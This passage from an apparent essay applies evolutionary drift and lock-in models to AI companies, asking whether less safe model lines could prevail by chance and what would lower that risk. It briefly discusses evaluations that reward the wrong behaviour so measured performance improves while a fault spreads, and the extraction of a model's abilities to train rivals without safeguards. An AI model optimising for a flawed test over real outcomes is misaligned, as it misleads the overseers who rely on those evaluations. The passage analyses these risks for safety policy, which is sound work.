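The newcomers on the street copied whole shops without checking whether the copies would do well, but AI developers test models first and can change the ones they don't like. Lo and Zhao compare three ways a population can adapt. In Darwinian adaptation, individuals inherit a behaviour and never change it, so the population improves only as better-adapted individuals become more common, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at the start. In Lamarckian adaptation, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed adaptation, they produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, agent-directed adaptation is the fastest in the long run and Darwinian adaptation the slowest.

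AI developers do a good deal of learning and testing, which weakens the case for drift. A company that is losing customers over a fault can remove the fault and keep its line, so the disadvantage may disappear before chance has much effect. But Lo and Zhao also show that if the tests reward the wrong behaviour, testing more variants only gets a lineage to that behaviour sooner, even while its measured performance improves. The fault then spreads because of a bad test, not by chance. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct this, but it may be slow.

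Companies also copy from one another without giving up their own lines. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities in order to train competing models, and warns that somebody could release those models without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging such copying, but the concern makes sense. If abilities are easier to copy than safeguards, copying produces less safe variants more often than safer ones, which is a mutation bias. Dalla Riva mentions a less deliberate route, in which text written by models ends up in the training data of later ones. A habit could spread to every line this way, even if no company gave up its own.

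Some safety features are separate from the model. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. A company can tighten or remove classifiers without retraining the model, so it makes little sense to describe their absence as fixed. The drift argument applies better to habits trained into a model and to company practices that carry over between releases.

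#### New entrants and separate markets

The number of competitors isn't constant either. Thinking Machines entered the index in July 2026 with two models, the better one about 12 points below the top. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, have been on average four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A newcomer can start from one of these instead of training a model from scratch. A takeover by a less safe line therefore need not be permanent, because an entrant could bring back a safer design, though entrants can just as easily bring in a less safe one.

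Several lines can also survive by serving different customers. According to Pejic, Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, while ChatGPT still leads among consumers. If businesses and consumers choose separately, each market is a separate small population. With three lines in a market, a less safe one with a 10% disadvantage has a 30% chance of taking over that market, but this would not win it customers in the other.

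A less safe line can do harm without prevailing. Suppose each line independently has a 10% chance of containing some dangerous fault. The chance that at least one line has it is 27% with three lines, 41% with five and 57% with eight. Adding competitors can therefore make an accident more likely even where it makes the worse line less likely to prevail. For a fault that could do great damage from a single company's servers, the chance that any line has it matters more than the chance of fixation.

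#### Governments and shared decisions

A government can take a line of models out of competition regardless of what customers think of it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the dispute behind the suspension of Fable 5. The Trump administration imposed export controls on the model because it feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards. After working with the company for about two weeks, the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored access.

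The same government had acted against Anthropic earlier in the year for nearly the opposite reason. The Department of Defense called the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A government can thus act against a company for limits that seem too strict as well as for safeguards that seem too weak, so we can't assume that government action will always work against the less safe line. If a government permanently excluded one of the four safer lines in an industry of five, the chance that the less safe one takes over would rise from 16% to 21%.

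Sometimes one decision affects every line at once. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading companies seemed to be slowing down together, although they had no formal agreement. The White House was planning to vet the most capable models before wide release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test them, and other AI leaders had endorsed the idea.

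A rule that applies to every developer works the same way whether there are three lines of models or eighty. It removes any fault it catches from all of them, regardless of chance, but every company can pass with the same fault if the rule misses it. Bove reports that Anthropic planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way of scoring how serious a breach of a model's safeguards is. This should make models easier to compare, but a mistake in the scoring would affect all of them. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar systems as a risk of having many AI agents, and shared standards could make systems more similar.

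#### Twenty replacements

Drift also takes time. Among five lines, a new neutral line either takes over or disappears after an average of about ten replacements, and those that take over do so after an average of 20. Twenty replacements would take about six years if we counted each of Globaia's twelve changes of leader as one, which is far too generous, and 20 years if one company a year gave up its own line and adopted another's.

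A line's disadvantage is very unlikely to stay the same over such a period. The top score on the index has risen from 122 to 174 since GPT-4, in less than four years. In another six or 20 years, the customers, laws and models will probably have changed so much that the original difference between the lines no longer matters. This is probably the most serious objection to applying the fixation formula to AI companies, because the formula assumes that everything except chance stays constant.

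### Lock-in after an early lead

Chance can decide a competition much sooner if a lead reinforces itself. In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of two competing technologies that each become more useful as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and some prefer the first technology while others prefer the second. They follow their own preferences while the two have similar numbers of users. Once one technology is far enough ahead, its larger number of users outweighs those preferences, and every later adopter chooses it.

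Suppose that a lead of three adopters is enough to win. If the two tastes are equally common, the contest lasts nine adopters on average, and each technology wins half the time. If one technology is worse, so that only 47% of adopters naturally prefer it, the same odds as for the off-putting green awning, it still wins 42% of the time. Green would win as often on a street of six shops that started with three of each colour. If the lead has to reach ten, the worse technology wins 26% of the time.

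After that point, the two kinds of luck work differently. Luck matters less on a street with more shops, but in Arthur's model a million later customers make no difference, because they all follow the leader. A better variant that reappears on the street also has at least a 1/N chance of winning the street back, whereas a better technology that arrives after lock-in starts with no users and loses unless it is much better. The naming games in which a group could stay on either word once everybody used it are closer to Arthur's model than to the Moran process.

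Economists disagree about how often this has happened. In 1990, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, because they thought there was little good evidence that other layouts were better. In AI, the evidence is also mixed. Pejic argues that money often translates directly into better models, so access to capital protects the companies that have it, and that Anthropic's listing has narrowed OpenAI's path to its own. This is the kind of feedback Arthur had in mind. But GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, by far the longest lead since March 2023, and rivals still overtook it. A lead in model quality evidently doesn't lock in by itself. A lead in customers or capital might, and the industry would then be left with whatever safety practices the winner happened to have.

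### What would lower the risk

Increasing a less safe line's disadvantage makes it less likely to prevail by luck, but small increases do little when there are few competitors. To halve its chance of a takeover compared with a neutral line, the disadvantage would have to be about 44% with three lines, 26% with five and 16% with eight. Customers who mildly prefer safer models would not create a disadvantage that large, but a regulator that keeps unsafe models off the market could, as could large buyers who refuse to use them. Either would have to identify which models are unsafe, or the pressure would favour models that only look safe. For this reason, Lo and Zhao conclude that independent evaluation has to keep pace with AI development.

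Making less safe variants rarer can greatly reduce the time a small industry spends in the less safe state. With five lines and a 10% disadvantage for less safe ones, the industry is in that state 40% of the time in the long run if both kinds of variant arise equally often. If less safe variants arise a third as often as safer ones, this falls to 18%, about the same effect as raising the disadvantage to 32%. In an industry of 50 lines, selection would already keep the less safe state to about 0.6% of the time, so making less safe variants rarer would add little.

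This remedy also works if we are wrong about the direction of selection. If less safe lines have a 10% advantage and there are five lines, the industry is in the less safe state 59% of the time. Making less safe variants a third as common lowers this to 33%. Companies can reduce the number of such variants by testing models before release and sharing safety methods with rivals. They can also make it harder to copy abilities without safeguards. For example, when Anthropic's classifiers flag a possible attempt to use Fable 5 to train a competing model, they pass the requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

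Being able to return to an earlier model also makes it easier to leave the less safe state. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, Opus 4.8 was immediately available as a substitute. It scores about five points lower, so anyone who switched lost roughly four months of progress. But a company that discovered a fault after a year and returned to a model from before the fault would be about 14 points behind the leader, which in the September data would have put it behind nine rivals. Companies would be reluctant to do that unless their rivals had to do the same.

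An older model is also useful only if it lacks the fault. In Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. That is reassuring about Mythos 5, but it also means the two might share a fault that the assessment missed, especially if the fault came from the way the company trains all its models. A model from a different lineage would be a better reserve, but one will be available only while several lineages survive.
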